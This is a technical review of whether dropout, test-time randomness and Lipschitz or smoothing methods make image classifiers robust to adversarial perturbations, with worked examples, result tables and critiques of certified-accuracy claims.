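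Wang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Defensive Dropout for Hardening Deep Neural Networks under Adversarial Attacks*, give some evidence that the type of attack matters in this way. They used convolutional networks with dropout in one fully connected layer and counted an attack as successful only if the network predicted the wrong class that the attacker had chosen beforehand. Besides the one-step method, they ran two iterative attacks. The saliency-map attack repeatedly changes the most influential pixels, and the Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest L2 change that succeeds.

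| Dataset and attack | Baseline success (%) | Dropout in training only (%) | Dropout at test time too (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, one step | 32.48 | 15.87 | 13.89 |
| MNIST, one step | 40.67 | 22.74 | 16.44 |
| MNIST, saliency map | 91.89 | 90.67 | 26.78 |
| MNIST, Carlini-Wagner | 100 | 100 | 13.89 |

Training with dropout roughly halved the one-step attack's success rate but barely affected the other two attacks. But the Carlini-Wagner attack has no fixed limit on how much it can change an image, so it nearly always succeeds against a network without randomness, and a 100% success rate does not measure how much the images had to change. A fairer test would give the one-step attack and an iterative attack the same limit. Yang and colleagues' ten-step PGD attack is closer to such a test, and dropout gave ordinarily trained networks no protection against it.

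*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) tested dropout on classifiers that detect network intrusions. Across several architectures, a dropout rate of 0.5 did not significantly change how often gradient-based attacks succeeded, and the 95% confidence intervals overlapped heavily. This agrees with most of the image experiments but cannot replace them, because network traffic data is very different from photographs.

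### Dropout at test time

Dropout at test time could protect a classifier even if the trained function is as steep as before, because the attacker does not know which units will be off when the classifier processes the altered image. An attack that works against one mask may fail against another.

The last column of the table seems to support this. On MNIST, a test-time dropout rate of 0.1 reduced the Carlini-Wagner attack's success rate from 100% to 24.66%. A dropout rate of 0.5 reduced it to 13.89% but also lowered test accuracy by 0.8 points. On CIFAR-10, a dropout rate of 0.7 reduced the attack's success rate to 43.33%. Wang and colleagues attribute the effect to the gradients, which vary more from mask to mask as the dropout rate rises.

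The way the attack works suggests a less favourable explanation. Because it looks for the smallest successful change, it can leave an image only just on the wrong side of the decision boundary, where a new mask may shift the logits enough to restore the correct class. Raising one of the attack's settings makes it aim for a larger lead over the correct class. A new mask is then less likely to restore that class, but the attack has to change the image more.

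Stochastic activation pruning, Dhillon and colleagues' method, is a form of test-time dropout that favours strong units. For a layer of m units, it works as follows:

1. Give each unit a probability equal to its share of the layer's total absolute output.
2. Draw a unit at random with these probabilities, m times, allowing repeats.
3. Set every unit that never came up to zero.
4. Divide the output of each remaining unit by its chance of being drawn at least once, so that the average stays the same.

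In a layer of 100 units, a unit with 1% of the total output survives with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. A unit with 5% of the total survives 99% of the time. Because the strong units nearly always remain, the method works on a trained network without retraining. Dhillon and colleagues reported that it improved accuracy under attack, while ordinary dropout did not help. They suspected this was because training with dropout makes the network compute similar functions under all masks. The derivations are consistent with this, since the dropout penalty discourages outputs that vary with the mask and so reduces the randomness that a test-time defence needs.

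#### How randomness weakens an attack

Gradient attacks depend on finding whether raising or lowering each pixel value increases the loss. Suppose that raising a pixel value increases the loss at an average rate of 1 over all dropout masks, but that the rate under a single mask varies normally around this average with a standard deviation of 5. If every pixel behaves like this, except that the average rate is negative for some, a one-step attack has the following effect.

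| Masks averaged | Pixels moved in the right direction | Effect compared with the exact average gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 16% |
| 10 | 74% | 47% |
| 100 | 98% | 95% |

With one dropout mask, the attack loses 84% of its effect, although the classifier's average behaviour is no smoother. Averaging over 100 masks restores nearly all of the effect. The defence therefore makes the attack require more computation but does not remove the harmful change. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) argue in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that this extra computation should not count as robustness.

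The way successes are counted can also make a randomised classifier look more robust than it is. If it misclassifies an altered image half the time, a test with one attempt per image gives 50% robust accuracy, but an attacker who submits the same image ten times has a 99.9% chance of causing at least one error. The defender can prevent this by averaging the output over many dropout masks, but the average varies much less, so the attacker has a nearly fixed target.

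#### The re-evaluations

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a 2018 machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on making gradients uninformative. One of the seven was stochastic activation pruning, which Dhillon and colleagues had tested with only a single gradient step in their main comparisons. Athalye and colleagues used an iterative attack and averaged the gradient over ten random draws at every step. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 9% at a perturbation limit of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031, or about 8/255. Even when they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong all ten times out of ten, accuracy at the larger limit stayed below 10%.

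The original attack on stochastic activation pruning was tested against a faulty implementation of the defence. Dhillon and Carlini (2020), in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning*, explain that this implementation did not average the output over several passes and pruned fewer units to compensate. The attack no longer worked against a correct implementation with outputs averaged over 100 passes. Even after more than 10,000 steps, it produced the chosen wrong class for fewer than half the images.

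Dhillon and Carlini then tried altered images computed on the same network without pruning, and 70% of these succeeded. An attack that ignores a defence should not do better than one that takes it into account, so this pointed to misleading gradients. Their final attack ran the pruned network to get its outputs but computed the gradients as if no units were missing. This small change reduced accuracy to 0.1%, which showed that the defence had withstood the earlier, well-designed attack for reasons unrelated to robustness.

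Ordinary test-time dropout did no better. *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) shares four authors with the 2018 paper on defensive dropout. The team ran PGD attacks of several sizes on CIFAR-10 networks and averaged the share that failed.

| Defence at test time | Test accuracy (%) | Attacks that failed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.17 | 29.18 |
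| Stochastic activation pruning | 79.16 | 29.40 |
| Dropout, rate 0.1 | 79.08 | 29.60 |
| Dropout, rate 0.3 | 78.65 | 29.63 |
| Dropout, rate 0.7 | 76.02 | 32.62 |

At a rate of 0.7, dropout stopped 3.4 percentage points more of the attacks but lowered test accuracy by 3.2 points. At a perturbation limit of 8/255, every attack on the dropout networks succeeded. The attacks in this table did not average over dropout masks. Averaging helped the attacker only slightly more, and switching dropout off while computing the altered image worked about as well.

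That last shortcut works because every mask gives a variation of the same full network. The 2019 paper proposes a defence that switches at random between separately trained blocks, so it has no such shared network. Nearly half of the PGD attacks with a perturbation limit of 8/255 failed against it. However, the attack took steps of 0.1, more than three times that limit, so a better-tuned attack might succeed more often.

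### Dropout uncertainty as an alarm

Test-time dropout can also be used to detect attacks. The user classifies an image under many dropout masks and measures how much the predictions differ. Suppose the first of two classes gets a probability of 0.99 under half the masks and 0.01 under the other half. The average is 0.5, the same as for an image that gets 0.5 under every mask. Mutual information separates the two cases. Entropy measures how undecided a prediction is, and mutual information is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. It is 0.64 in the first case and 0 in the second.

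In 2018, Lewis Smith and Yarin Gal studied the use of dropout uncertainty to detect adversarial examples, using images of digits and photographs of cats and dogs. They explained why mutual information seems effective for this, but also described cases in which dropout fails to indicate uncertainty. They proposed combining several dropout networks to improve the estimates.

More recently, *Attribution Graphs and Causal Probing for Mechanistic Discovery and Bias Repair* (2025) reported that dropout uncertainty stayed stable on unaltered photographs of celebrities' faces but rose sharply under one-step and iterative attacks, and concluded that it reliably flags suspicious images. This conclusion should be tested against an attacker who searches for a change that both causes misclassification and keeps the predictions consistent across dropout masks. Athalye and colleagues found that a different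 detector, based on the distances between an image and its neighbours, missed adversarial examples optimised for high confidence, which an attacker could produce without knowing about the detector.

### Adversarial training and early stopping

Adversarial training was one of the two defences whose robustness Athalye and colleagues could not reduce below the level originally claimed. It kept 47% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation limit of 0.031. By 2024, Brian Bartoldson and colleagues had reached about 74% at roughly the same limit (8/255), using larger networks and large amounts of synthetic training data. They measured this with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. Networks with ordinary training score close to zero in such tests, with or without dropout.

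Accuracy figures from different datasets are not directly comparable. For the face photographs, the 2025 paper reports that adversarial training restored accuracy under attack to between 72% and 76%. The classifier predicts attributes of a face, and if each attribute is a yes-or-no question, random guesses are right about half the time, compared with a tenth of the time on CIFAR-10.

Dropout might still help when added to adversarial training, as it did when Yang and colleagues combined it with TRADES. Stopping adversarial training early may provide some of this gain with less computation. In 2020, Leslie Rice, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter showed that robust accuracy on test images often peaks partway through adversarial training and then declines, while accuracy on the attacked training images keeps rising. Stopping near the peak matched the gains of almost all the improved versions of adversarial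 training proposed until then. None of the standard remedies for overfitting they tried, including weight penalties and mixup, did significantly better on its own than early stopping.

In Yang and colleagues' networks, dropout may therefore have been correcting overfitting that early stopping would have reduced anyway. Comparing the networks with each one stopped at its own peak, chosen on separate validation images, would show how much dropout adds.

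### What surviving an attack can show

Robust accuracy is only an upper estimate, because a failed attack may reflect a poor search. Athalye and colleagues list several signs of this:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one.
- Altered images from another network work better than those computed with full knowledge of the classifier.
- Random search finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
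- A larger limit does not increase the success rate, or an unlimited attack falls short of 100%.

Passing these checks does not prove that a defence is robust either. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) argues this for defences that inject noise, which usually weaken attacks by obscuring the gradient and so only appear robust.

Several attacks together give a tighter estimate of robust accuracy than any one of them, provided that the tester counts an image as robust only if it survives every attack. Suppose that, in a test set of 100 images, one attack succeeds on images 1 to 50 and another on images 41 to 80. Separately, the attacks give estimates of 50% and 60%, but only 20 images survive both, so the combined estimate is 20%. Athalye and colleagues recommend this worst-case count, along with at least one attack designed for the defence being tested.

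Even a thorough evaluation covers only the stated norm and size, and networks trained only on L-infinity attacks gain limited protection against other kinds of change. Showing that no change up to a given size can alter the classification requires a proof. Some defences have one, including randomised smoothing, which relies on randomness at test time.

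## Proofs: which methods guarantee robustness

Proofs of robustness for image classifiers start from either an upper limit on the classifier's slope or random noise added to the pixels, and dropout provides neither. The main formal guarantee for dropout training covers linear models facing a much weaker attacker than the ones used against photographs.

Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, distinguish robustness from the ability to prove it. A network may be hard to fool even if nobody can prove it. A linear classifier is easy to certify, because the distance from an image to its decision boundary has an exact formula, but that distance may be tiny. A certified radius also doesn't make the prediction correct, since a classifier can mistake a cat for a dog and still have a large certified radius around that image. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share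 of test images that a classifier gets right with a certified radius of at least a given size. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, and accuracy under attack is an upper bound. If a classifier has 40% certified accuracy at some radius and 55% accuracy under attacks of that size, its true robust accuracy is between 40% and 55%.

### From margin and slope to a radius

Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, proved a guarantee for individual images. Take an image x with predicted class c, and choose a distance R. For every other class j, let Mⱼ be the largest L2 norm of the difference between the gradients of logits c and j, over all points within R of x. The predicted class then cannot change within the radius

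smallest of: R, and (logit c − logit j)/Mⱼ for every other class j

The proof runs as follows.

1. Let g be logit c minus logit j. Class j can overtake class c only if g falls to zero.
2. Move in a straight line from x to the altered image. The total change in g is its slope along the line, added up over the length of the line.
3. If the move is no longer than R, the whole line lies in the region where the slope of g is at most Mⱼ. A move of length r therefore lowers g by at most r · Mⱼ.
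4. Class j stays behind as long as r · Mⱼ is smaller than the value of g at x. The class for which this fails first sets the radius.

Suppose the margin is 4 and the gradient difference is at most 20 within a distance R = 0.25, so the certified radius is 4/20 = 0.2. A smaller R of 0.1 might lower the limit on the gradient difference to 10, but the guarantee could not extend beyond 0.1. A larger R of 0.5 might raise the limit to 50, which would reduce the radius to 0.08. Hein and Andriushchenko search for the R that gives the largest certified radius. A class ranked below the second-highest logit can also limit the radius. In the first example, a class that trails by 6 with a gradient difference of up to 60 would reduce it to 0.1.

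The same proof works for L-infinity attacks if Mⱼ is the largest sum of absolute derivatives instead of the largest L2 norm. For a linear classifier the gradients are the same everywhere, and the radius is exactly the distance to the decision boundary.

The covering argument gives a simpler certificate, a radius equal to the margin divided by 2L, where L is a global Lipschitz constant for the logits. *Stable neural networks and connections to continuous dynamical systems* (Ehrhardt, Murari and Sherry, 2025) gives the same formula, which yields 0.2 again for a margin of 4 and L = 10. For the L2 norm, Brau and colleagues state a sharper result, the margin divided by √2 · L, which raises the radius to 0.28. Hein and Andriushchenko argue against using a global constant because an ideal classifier is nearly flat around its images and changes sharply between classes. A global constant reflects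 only the sharp changes, while a local one can be smaller in the flat regions.

### Guaranteed radii with dropout and other regularisers

Hein and Andriushchenko used their theorem to compare dropout, weight decay and their own penalty. Most of their classifiers had one hidden layer of 1,024 units, with a smooth version of ReLU so that the gradient exists everywhere. For such a network, they could compute an upper limit on Mⱼ. Moving the image by R changes a unit's summed input by at most R times the length of its weight vector, which limits how much the unit's slope can change. Combining these limits over all pairs of units gives a valid but pessimistic limit on Mⱼ, since the worst cases for different pairs may occur at different points. With more layers, the calculation would have to handle almost every path through the network separately.

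Their cross-Lipschitz penalty is the average squared distance between the gradients of two logits, taken over all pairs of logits and all training images. It is similar to a Jacobian penalty, but it does not change when the same function is added to every logit, which does not change the predictions either. They tried two learning rates and four strengths for each regulariser, then compared the average guaranteed radius and the average distance at which an L2 attack succeeded.

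| Data and network | Guaranteed radius | Attack distance |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one hidden layer | Better with the cross-Lipschitz penalty | Better with the cross-Lipschitz penalty |
| CIFAR-10, one hidden layer | No significant advantage for the penalty | Good with the penalty when training used altered copies of the images |
| German traffic signs, one hidden layer | Slightly smaller with dropout than with the other two | Similar for dropout and the penalty, smaller for weight decay |
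| CIFAR-10, 32-layer residual network | No bound available | Two to three times larger with the penalty than with dropout or weight decay |

For one handwritten 1, the attack needed an L2 change of 1.2 with weight decay, 1.1 with dropout and 2.6 with the cross-Lipschitz penalty. The first two altered images still clearly showed a 1, while the third looked like something between a 1 and an 8. For a second digit, the changes were 1.1, 1.1 and 2.7. These are results for only two images, but they match the trend on MNIST.

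Dropout did best on the traffic signs, where its network was clearly the most accurate of the three and as hard to attack as the one trained with the penalty. Even there, its guaranteed radii were slightly smaller than the penalty's. But on the residual network, the penalty made training ten times slower and slightly lowered test accuracy.

Hein and Andriushchenko also computed each radius from a global bound, using the norms of the two layers. The table gives the average ratio of the global radius to the local one.

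| Dataset | No regulariser | Dropout | Weight decay | Cross-Lipschitz penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.21 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.17 |

For the dropout network on CIFAR-10, the layer norms gave a provable radius about an eighth as large as the local calculation did. On both datasets, layer norms overestimated the local slope more with dropout than with weight decay. Jiang and colleagues' finding that spectral bounds tend to rise with the dropout rate may therefore be weak evidence about the slope near real images. However, a low ratio of the layer-norm radius to the local radius does not mean that either radius is large.

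### Why measured slopes and layer norms are not enough

A certificate of robustness requires an upper bound on the slope throughout a neighbourhood, but the largest Jacobian norm over a sample of images is only a lower bound on the maximum slope. A classifier with a low measured slope may well be robust, but the measurement cannot prove it.

For the small classifier that Khromov and Singh trained on points in a plane, a margin of 10 and the divisor √2 · L give a radius of 0.052 from the lower bound on L (135.8), 0.049 from the densely sampled estimate (144.2) and 0.018 from the upper bound (389.1). Only the radius from the upper bound is guaranteed, and the one from the lower bound is about 6% too large even by the sampled estimate. Khromov and Singh found that this classifier was steepest near its decision boundary, so the slope can increase as an attack pushes an image towards the boundary.

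For deep networks, the usual upper bound is valid but too loose to be useful. The two bounds for ResNet50 differ by about 40 orders of magnitude, so if the lower bound gave a radius of 0.01, the upper bound would certify a radius of only about 10⁻⁴². The smallest change to a stored image, one brightness step in one pixel value, has a length of about 0.004, so the certificate would cover no altered image. The upper bound was already around 10²⁷ before training.

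Dropout does not directly tighten this bound, and leaving it on at test time loosens it. *Lipschitz Multiscale Deep Equilibrium Models* (Sato and Iiduka, 2026) gives the Lipschitz constant of an active dropout layer as 1/(1-p), because the layer multiplies each surviving output by that factor. Five such layers with p = 0.5 multiply the network's bound by 32.

Large layer norms do not imply low robustness. Liang and Huang (2020), in *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness*, prove that a ReLU network can have arbitrarily large layer norms and a Lipschitz constant of zero. For example, a network can multiply one pixel by K, apply ReLU, multiply by −K and apply ReLU again. The first ReLU never gives a negative number, so the second always gives zero. Liang and Huang also prove that if images of different classes are far enough apart, a network can classify all of them correctly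 under attack and still have an arbitrarily large Lipschitz constant, because its steep regions can lie away from the images.

In experiments on CIFAR-10, penalties on layer norms usually improved test accuracy but did not make networks robust. Robust accuracy was close to zero with every penalty tested under changes of 4/255 or 8/255. The table compares networks trained without a penalty to those trained with the strongest weight decay, under a very small attack of 1/255.

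| Network | Test accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 90.4 → 91.6 | 60.2 → 56.3 |
| ResNet-18 | 93.2 → 94.3 | 37.0 → 28.2 |
| SENet-18 | 93.1 → 94.2 | 35.7 → 23.5 |
| RegNetX | 91.8 → 93.6 | 34.8 → 23.7 |

Milder limits sometimes helped. Capping the singular values of ResNet-18's layers at 1.5 raised robust accuracy to 43.2%. (Singular values are the factors by which a matrix stretches in its different directions, and the largest is the spectral norm.) Liang and Huang suggest that strong limits on the norms may force a network to give up local smoothness to stay accurate. Batch normalisation is another possible explanation, because it can restore the slope that weight decay removes. Liang and Huang also found that adversarially trained networks had layer norms at least as large as those of ordinary networks, so robustness does not require small norms, even though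 they can support a proof of it.

### The guarantee for dropout in linear models

*Machine Learning's Dropout Training is Distributionally Robust Optimal* (Blanchet, Kang and colleagues, 2020) proves that dropout training makes generalised linear models, such as logistic regression, robust to a particular kind of random error in their features. In the proof, an opponent multiplies every feature by a random error. The opponent may choose any distribution for these errors, as long as they are independent, average 1 and lie between 0 and 1/(1-p), where p is the dropout probability. Dropout noise is the choice that increases the expected loss most, so the weights that minimise the expected dropout loss also minimise the worst expected loss that this opponent can cause.

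The reason is that the loss is convex.

1. Hold all the errors but one fixed. As a function of the remaining error, the loss never rises above the straight line between its values at 0 and 1/(1-p).
2. The average height of that line is the same for every distribution with an average of 1.
3. An error that takes only the two extreme values reaches this height, so no other distribution does more damage. To average 1, it must be 0 with probability p and 1/(1-p) otherwise, which is dropout noise.
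4. Repeat the argument for each feature.

For a single feature equal to 1, a weight of 2 and an example of the first class, the logistic loss is 0.13 without noise. With p = 0.5, noise that spreads the feature's value evenly between 0 and 2 raises the expected loss to 0.20, and dropout noise raises it to 0.36.

An attacker on an image classifier has far more freedom than Blanchet and colleagues' opponent, who picks one distribution of errors for all examples and applies the errors to each feature independently. An attacker can look at each image, work out in which direction each pixel affects the score, and change all the pixels together. With 784 features equal to 1, weights of 0.05 and −0.05, and again p = 0.5, independent dropout noise shifts the score by about 1.4 (one standard deviation). An attacker who could choose each factor between 0 and 2 would shift it by 39.2. Attackers can also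 brighten a black pixel, which no multiplicative error can do. The theorem limits an average loss, but an attacker needs to succeed on only one image.

The theorem does not extend to deep networks, because their loss is not convex in the pixels. In Helmbold and Long's example of a negative dropout penalty, the expected loss was 64 without noise and 54 with dropout noise. The theorem could apply to the last layer of a network if the hidden layers stay fixed, but it would then protect against random errors in the hidden units instead of changes to the image.

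### Randomised smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, obtained a guarantee that holds for any base classifier, however steep it is. Their method adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, classifies the noisy image, repeats this many times and outputs the most common class. Let p_A be the probability of that class and p_B the probability of the next most common one. The certified L2 radius is

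R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a position on the standard normal curve, measured in standard deviations. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the positions are 1.28 and −1.28, so the radius is 0.25 · 2.56 ≈ 0.64.

The proof depends only on the noise:

1. Changing the image by a distance r moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by r without changing its shape.
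2. The base classifier assigns some set of images to the leading class, and this set has probability p_A under the original cloud. The probability falls the most if the boundary of the set is flat and perpendicular to the move.
3. In that worst case, the probability after the move is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ), where Φ is the inverse of Φ⁻¹. By the same argument, the probability of the second class can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ).
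4. The predicted class is safe until the two are equal, which happens at r = R.

In the example, a change of 0.3 can lower the leading class from 0.9 to 0.75 and raise the other from 0.1 to 0.25. A change of 0.64 can bring both to 0.5.

Smoothing can be seen as a way to build a function with a known Lipschitz constant. By step 3, the score σ · Φ⁻¹(probability of a class) changes by at most r when the image moves by r, so its Lipschitz constant is at most 1. Because of the averaging, this holds even if the underlying network is not smooth. Cohen and colleagues' radius is half the margin between two such scores, which is the certificate margin/(2L) with L = 1.

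Nobody can compute p_A exactly, so the user estimates it from a sample of noisy copies. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies per image and accepted a 0.1% chance of an invalid certificate. These settings limit the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies receive the same class, the lower bound on p_A is only 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 3.8σ. More noise allows larger radii but also hides more of the image. On ImageNet, the ordinary accuracy of Cohen and colleagues' classifiers fell from 67% with σ = 0.25 to 57% with σ = 0.5 and 44% with σ = 1.

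*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) describes this L2 radius as the strongest known. The L-infinity guarantee it implies is much weaker. For a CIFAR-10 image, an L2 radius of 0.64 covers every change of up to 0.64/√3,072 ≈ 0.0116 in each pixel value, or about 3/255. For a 224 by 224 ImageNet image, it covers changes of less than 0.5/255.

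### Dropout masks instead of Gaussian noise

Dropout masks alone give almost no robustness guarantee, although a majority vote over many of them resembles randomised smoothing. The derivation below is original to this report and is not a published theorem.

1. Suppose dropout acts on one hidden layer, and a change to the image alters the outputs of m units in that layer before the mask takes effect.
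2. Classify the original and the altered image with the same mask. If the mask drops all m altered units, the later layers receive identical inputs and the two predictions agree.
3. This happens with probability p^m. The predictions can therefore differ with probability at most 1 − p^m, and the probability of any class can change by at most this amount.
4. The leading class is sure to stay ahead only if p_A − p_B is greater than 2(1 − p^m).

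| Altered units | Largest change in a class probability, p = 0.5 | Largest change in a class probability, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.651 |

At a dropout rate of p = 0.5, no certificate is possible if even one unit is altered, because the lead would have to exceed 1. At p = 0.9, a certificate can cover at most six altered units. An attack that changes every pixel slightly will usually alter nearly all the active units of a layer. To tolerate 1,000 altered units, the dropout rate would have to exceed 0.9993, and on average fewer than one of those units would then be switched on.

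Counting masks more carefully would not tighten the bound much. A surviving unit passes on its exact value, so a later layer could in principle tell the two images apart whenever at least one altered unit survives. If all m altered units are active for both images and each is dropped with probability p, the shift in a class probability therefore has an exact limit of 1 − p^m for arbitrary later layers. This limit is the same whether a unit's output changes by 0.000001 or by 10. Gaussian noise added to the image, by contrast, blurs small differences. With σ = 0.5, a change of length 0.1 to the image can shift a class probability by at most 0.08.

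A certificate could account for the size of the change if the user had an upper limit on how steeply the later layers respond. But an upper limit on the slope of the whole network gives a certificate without dropout. The mask argument shows only that the randomness of dropout classifiers does not prove robustness, and it does not show that these classifiers are vulnerable. Test-time dropout has also failed under stronger attacks, which is separate evidence against it.

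### Dropping pixels

The same argument does give a useful certificate when pixels are deleted at random and the attacker can change only a few of them. In *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) keep a small random set of pixels, mark the rest as missing and classify what remains. They repeat this many times and take the most common class. The network needs a special code for missing pixels to distinguish them from black ones, and it trains on images with most pixels missing.

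Suppose an image has 784 pixels, the method keeps 45 and an attacker changes 8. The attack has no effect if the 45 kept pixels include none of the 8. The probability of this is

(739/784) · (738/783) · … · (732/777) ≈ 0.622

The attack can therefore change the probability of any class by at most 0.378. If the leading class starts with a probability above 0.878, its probability stays above 0.5 after any such attack. With 11 changed pixels, the leading class needs a probability above 0.98, and with 12, no probability is high enough for a certificate.

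Levine and Feizi certified more than half of the MNIST test images against any change to up to 8 pixels. The attacker may turn those pixels fully black or white, which a small L2 or L-infinity limit would forbid. But if the attacker can change all 784 pixels, even by one brightness step each, every random sample of pixels includes a changed one, and the method can't guarantee anything.

Independent dropout on the pixels with p = 0.943 would give almost the same result as randomised ablation, since 1 − p⁸ is then about 0.38. Randomised ablation works because it deletes about 94% of the image and the attack is sparse. Ordinary dropout uses a far lower rate, and a small change to many pixels affects most of the hidden units.

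### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Randomised smoothing and Lipschitz-constrained networks currently lead in certified accuracy against L2 attacks. A network with a known Lipschitz constant yields a certificate from the margin after a single pass, while smoothing may need 100,000 passes and leaves a small chance that the certificate is wrong. Formal verification tries to prove that a given trained network is robust, and can in principle handle one trained with dropout. However, Brau and colleagues note that complete verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, which makes it impractical for large ones.

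The main difficulty with Lipschitz-constrained networks is making the product of the layer norms a tight bound without losing accuracy. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve the length of every vector. No layer therefore amplifies a change, and the bound avoids the looseness that arises when layers stretch along different directions. Earlier designs computed an orthogonal matrix from unconstrained weights at every step, which was slow. LipNeXt instead rotates the existing matrix, with at most five extra matrix multiplications per update. Small rounding errors build up, so the method restores exact orthogonality after each pass through the data.

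LipNeXt also replaces convolutions with shifts that move parts of the feature map one position sideways, up or down. Hu and colleagues prove that a single-channel convolution with wrapped-around edges preserves all distances only if its filter has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter only shifts the image and possibly reverses its sign. The network avoids attention layers, whose Lipschitz constant is hard to control.

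According to Hu and colleagues, most earlier Lipschitz-constrained systems had at most 32 million parameters, often underfitted even CIFAR-100 and did much worse on ImageNet. Their LipNeXt model has versions with one to two billion parameters. They report that it has the best ordinary and certified accuracy among the methods they compare on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a reduced version of ImageNet. On the full ImageNet, its certified accuracy at a radius of 1 is up to 8 percentage points higher than that of earlier Lipschitz-constrained networks.

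*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (Dhar, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compares both families with its own hybrid, HyCAS, which combines layers of limited slope with internal random noise. The table shows certified accuracy, in percent, at three radii; at radius 0, this is the certified classifier's ordinary accuracy. Smoothing uses σ = 0.5 throughout. Adaptive smoothing adjusts the noise to the image, and SLL is a Lipschitz-constrained layer design from 2023.

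| Method | CIFAR-10, radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | ImageNet, radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary smoothing | 65.2 | 41.3 | 23.2 | 57 | 46 | 37 |
| Adaptive smoothing | 78.4 | 50.2 | 31.8 | 68.1 | 50.3 | 39.1 |
| SLL | 77.9 | 48.7 | 24.4 | 67.3 | 49.1 | 39.1 |
| HyCAS | 80.7 | 54.8 | 36.8 | 69.2 | 53.9 | 41.1 |

The ImageNet figures for ordinary smoothing come from Cohen and colleagues. Dhar and colleagues list almost the same accuracies at half the radii, probably by mistake, which makes ordinary smoothing look much weaker than it is. They also give two sets of results for SLL, one for each noise level, although a Lipschitz certificate involves no noise.

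There is another reason to be cautious about the HyCAS figures. Dhar and colleagues argue that each HyCAS block has a Lipschitz constant of at most 2, and that a network of many such blocks has the same limit. The second claim does not follow from the first, because two blocks in a row could have a constant of 4, and ten could have one of 1,024. Smoothing alone cannot account for all the results. With σ = 0.25, HyCAS has a reported certified accuracy of 8.5% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2, eight times the standard deviation of the noise. Under Cohen and colleagues' formula, certifying a radius that large would require about 10¹⁶ noisy copies of each image.

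The table also omits the best smoothing result. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) used a pretrained image-generation model to remove the added noise, then passed the image to a large pretrained classifier. They reported 71% certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5, well above every method in the table. The strength of the underlying networks therefore matters a great deal, and comparisons between certification methods should hold it fixed.

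These guarantees still reduce accuracy on unperturbed images. In Dhar and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, raising σ from 0.25 to 0.5 lowers this accuracy from 75.3% to 65.2% for ordinary smoothing and from 85.4% to 80.7% for HyCAS. Yang and colleagues' ordinarily trained network reached 93.8% on the same dataset, though with a different architecture. Liang and Huang tested an earlier Lipschitz-constrained network, whose CIFAR-10 accuracy fell from 72.2% on unperturbed images to 8.4% under an L-infinity attack of 8/255. Such an attack can have an L2 length of 1.74, and few of the CIFAR-10 certificates in Dhar and colleagues' comparison extend that far.
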